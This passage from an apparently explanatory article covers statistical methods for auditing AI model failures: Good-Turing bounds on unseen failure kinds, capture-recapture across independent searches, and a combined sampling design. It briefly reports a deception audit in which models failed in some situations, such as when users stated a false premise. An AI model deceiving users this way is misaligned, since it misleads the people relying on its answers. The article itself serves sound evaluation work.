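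For AI models, the auditor must also decide what counts as one kind of failure. "Wrong medical advice" could be one kind or hundreds. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) divided 1,533 recordings from wearable sensors into 14, then 44, then 78 categories, and the finer divisions left a larger share of activity in categories with little data. In the extreme case, every failure is its own category, and the Good-Turing estimate equals the failure rate. But if the categories are too coarse, a very dangerous failure can count as already seen because it shares a category with a mild one.

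*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) turns the estimate into an upper bound that a developer can check after every case. The bound uses the same kind of imaginary gambler as the confidence sequences in audit sampling. The researchers tested it on about 5,000 coding-agent sessions from public software projects, with failures grouped into 538 kinds. In simulated audits, their bound was lower than two bounds based on Good-Turing, and it stayed above the true chance throughout 97.3% of the audits.

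The true chance that the next session would contain a new kind of failure fell slowly, from about 15% at the start to below 10% after 3,000 sessions. The method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to establish that this chance was below 10%. Using an automated grader with random checks reduced the number of sessions that needed a trusted label to 896, but raised the total number of sessions to 8,943.

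The method also works if the auditor oversamples some tasks, as long as the sampling ratios are known and limited. It does not account for the severity of failures. Li and colleagues point out that no sampling method can bound the expected harm from unseen failures if an extremely unlikely failure could do unlimited damage.

#### Comparing two independent searches

Capture-recapture estimates how many kinds of failure remain from the overlap between two searches. Ecologists developed it to count animals by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If the searches find n₁ and n₂ kinds, with m in common, a standard version called Chapman's estimate gives a total of

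N̂ = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1

*What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) uses capture-recapture to check two automated searches of 2,000 prediction markets. One search flagged 49 markets and the other flagged 56, including 30 that both flagged. The second search therefore found 61% of the markets that the first one flagged. If it also found 61% of all the relevant markets, there are about 91 in total (95% interval: 78 to 104). Together the searches flagged 75, so they missed about 16.

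This assumes that the second search is no more likely to find a failure the first search found than one it missed. Suppose a model has 100 kinds of failure, of which 50 are obvious and 50 obscure, and each search finds 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the obscure ones. Each would find about 50 kinds, with about 41 in common. The formula gives a total of 61, and the searches have found 59 between them, so the auditor would conclude that only two kinds remain, when there are actually 41.

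Human testers are likely to make this mistake, because they tend to look in the same places. *STAR* (2024), a study of red-teaming, warns that testers naturally drift towards familiar or easily exploited weaknesses, especially when they are rewarded for finding obvious harms. Using different AI models as searchers may help. In *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), models from OpenAI, Google and xAI each missed different planted defects, and together they found them all. But when searches miss different things, they overlap less than they would by chance, so the formula's estimate of the total is too high rather than too low.

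Incident reports may be a better second search than another team of testers, since they come from people who weren't looking for failures. The two searches still wouldn't be independent, though, because obvious failures are easier for both users and testers to notice.

Software engineers have used the method since the 1990s to decide when to stop inspecting a document for defects. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) states that suitable results require at least four inspectors, which suggests that an estimate from two searches is very rough.

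With three or more lists, an auditor can allow for some kinds of dependence between them. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested this on a similar problem, estimating how many AI agent actions were missing from every log. In a live test where the logging software crashed and restarted, the 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro had discarded another 23 runs, and counting them all as misses would lower the success rate from 97% to just under 90%.

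Small violations of the assumptions did much more damage. In a simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose a fifth more of the actions that left no trace in the system's final state, which served as the third record. The intervals then contained the true count only 19% of the time but were barely wider than before, so an auditor could not have detected the problem from the output. Capture-recapture is therefore most useful as a warning when the overlap is small, because a large overlap is only weak evidence that few failures remain.

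### A combined design for 10,000 graded cases

An auditor who can grade 10,000 cases can draw some from traffic and use the rest to cover what traffic misses. Suppose the log holds a million conversations, and a filter labels 10,000 of them as severe uses, such as questions about medicine doses or requests to delete files. The auditor could divide the graded cases as follows, with results invented for illustration.

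| Part of the sample | Cases | Failures | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw from the whole log | 6,000 | 7 | All conversations in the log |
| Extra random draw from the severe uses in the log | 800 | 19 | Severe uses in the log |
| Task grid, with 100 cases in each of 24 cells | 2,400 | 72 | Each cell separately |
| Severe cases written by specialists | 800 | 120 | Those cases only |

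The grid covers situations that are rare or absent in the log, including a payment tool due for release next month. The specialists write attacks and emergencies that would be disastrous if the model handled them badly.

#### Results that can be pooled

The auditor can pool the first two parts, because every conversation in the log had a known chance of selection in each. Suppose 60 of the 6,000 random conversations were severe uses, and one of the seven failures was among them. With the extra draw, the auditor has 860 severe uses with 20 failures, a rate of 2.3%. The other 5,940 conversations had six failures, a rate of 0.10%. Weighting each group by its share of the log gives

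0.99 × 0.101% + 0.01 × 2.33% ≈ 0.123%

The extra draw barely changes the precision of the overall failure rate, but it lets the auditor estimate the rate for severe uses much more precisely. With one failure in 60 cases, the 95% interval for severe uses would run from 0.04% to 8.9%. With 20 failures in 860 cases, it runs from about 1.4% to 3.6%.

The other two parts do not belong in this average. Adding up all the cases would give 218 failures in 10,000, or 2.18%, which is about 18 times the rate in the log and is not the failure rate of any population. The auditor could make this figure almost any size by having the specialists write more cases.

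Each cell of the grid therefore needs its own result. A cell with no failures in 100 cases has an upper bound of about 3%, or about 6% if the auditor wants 95% confidence in the bounds for all 24 cells at once. These bounds assume that the cases in a cell are drawn at random from a larger set, such as the fillings of a template. The useful results from the specialists' cases are what went wrong and whether it happens again. The 15% failure rate mostly reflects how hard the specialists tried.

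The auditor can still combine the parts of the audit when looking for unseen kinds of failure. Suppose three kinds appear exactly once in the 6,000 random conversations. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next conversation contains a kind not seen in that sample is then 3/6,000, or 0.05%. If two of the three also turned up in the grid or among the specialists' cases, the estimated chance that the next conversation contains a kind not found anywhere in the audit is about 1/6,000, or 0.017%. With so few cases, this is a very rough estimate.

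The combined design loses little precision. Its standard error for the overall failure rate is 0.041 percentage points, about 17% larger than the roughly 0.035 points the auditor would get by drawing all 10,000 cases at random from the log. An auditor who needs to establish a very low failure rate in ordinary traffic would lose more, since 6,000 cases without a failure give an upper bound of 0.05% and 10,000 give 0.03%.

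How the auditor splits the cases among the log, the grid and the specialists should depend on what the auditor most needs to know. For an update to a chatbot with stable traffic, most of the cases could come from the log. For an agent with new powers, the log may be such a poor guide that more than half should come from the grid and the specialists.

#### The objection that grid weights are arbitrary

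A critic could say that the grid average has the same fault as the meaningless total of 2.18%. Nobody uses a model in equal shares of 24 situations, and splitting one cell into three would nearly triple its weight in the average. By this argument, traffic weights at least reflect how people use the model rather than how a designer chose to divide the grid.

The objection is right about the grid's average (3% in this example), but most uses of a grid don't need an average. If a new model fails less often than the old one in every cell, its average failure rate is lower under any weights. Fogliato and colleagues recommend dividing the cases according to the comparisons the auditor wants to make, with equal numbers in each cell as a simple default and more in the cells that matter most. In their deception audit, which covered four situations, the pass rate ranged from 77% when users stated a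 false premise to 87% when they asked for an official position. Any weighting of the four situations gives a pass rate within that range, and readers who know their own mix of situations can calculate theirs.

Weighting by traffic is also a choice. A person who sends 100 messages a day counts 100 times as much as someone who sends one, and a language that accounts for 0.1% of requests gets almost no weight.

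The designer's choice of cells is harder to defend, because the test will miss any failure in a situation that no cell covers. The best remedy is probably to keep comparing the grid with incident reports and to add a cell whenever a report describes a situation it doesn't cover. How finely the designer divides the grid also affects the worst result. If the true failure rate were 3% in all 24 cells, at least one would still show 7% or more about half the time. An auditor can deal with this by fixing the grid before seeing any results and testing the worst cell again with new cases.
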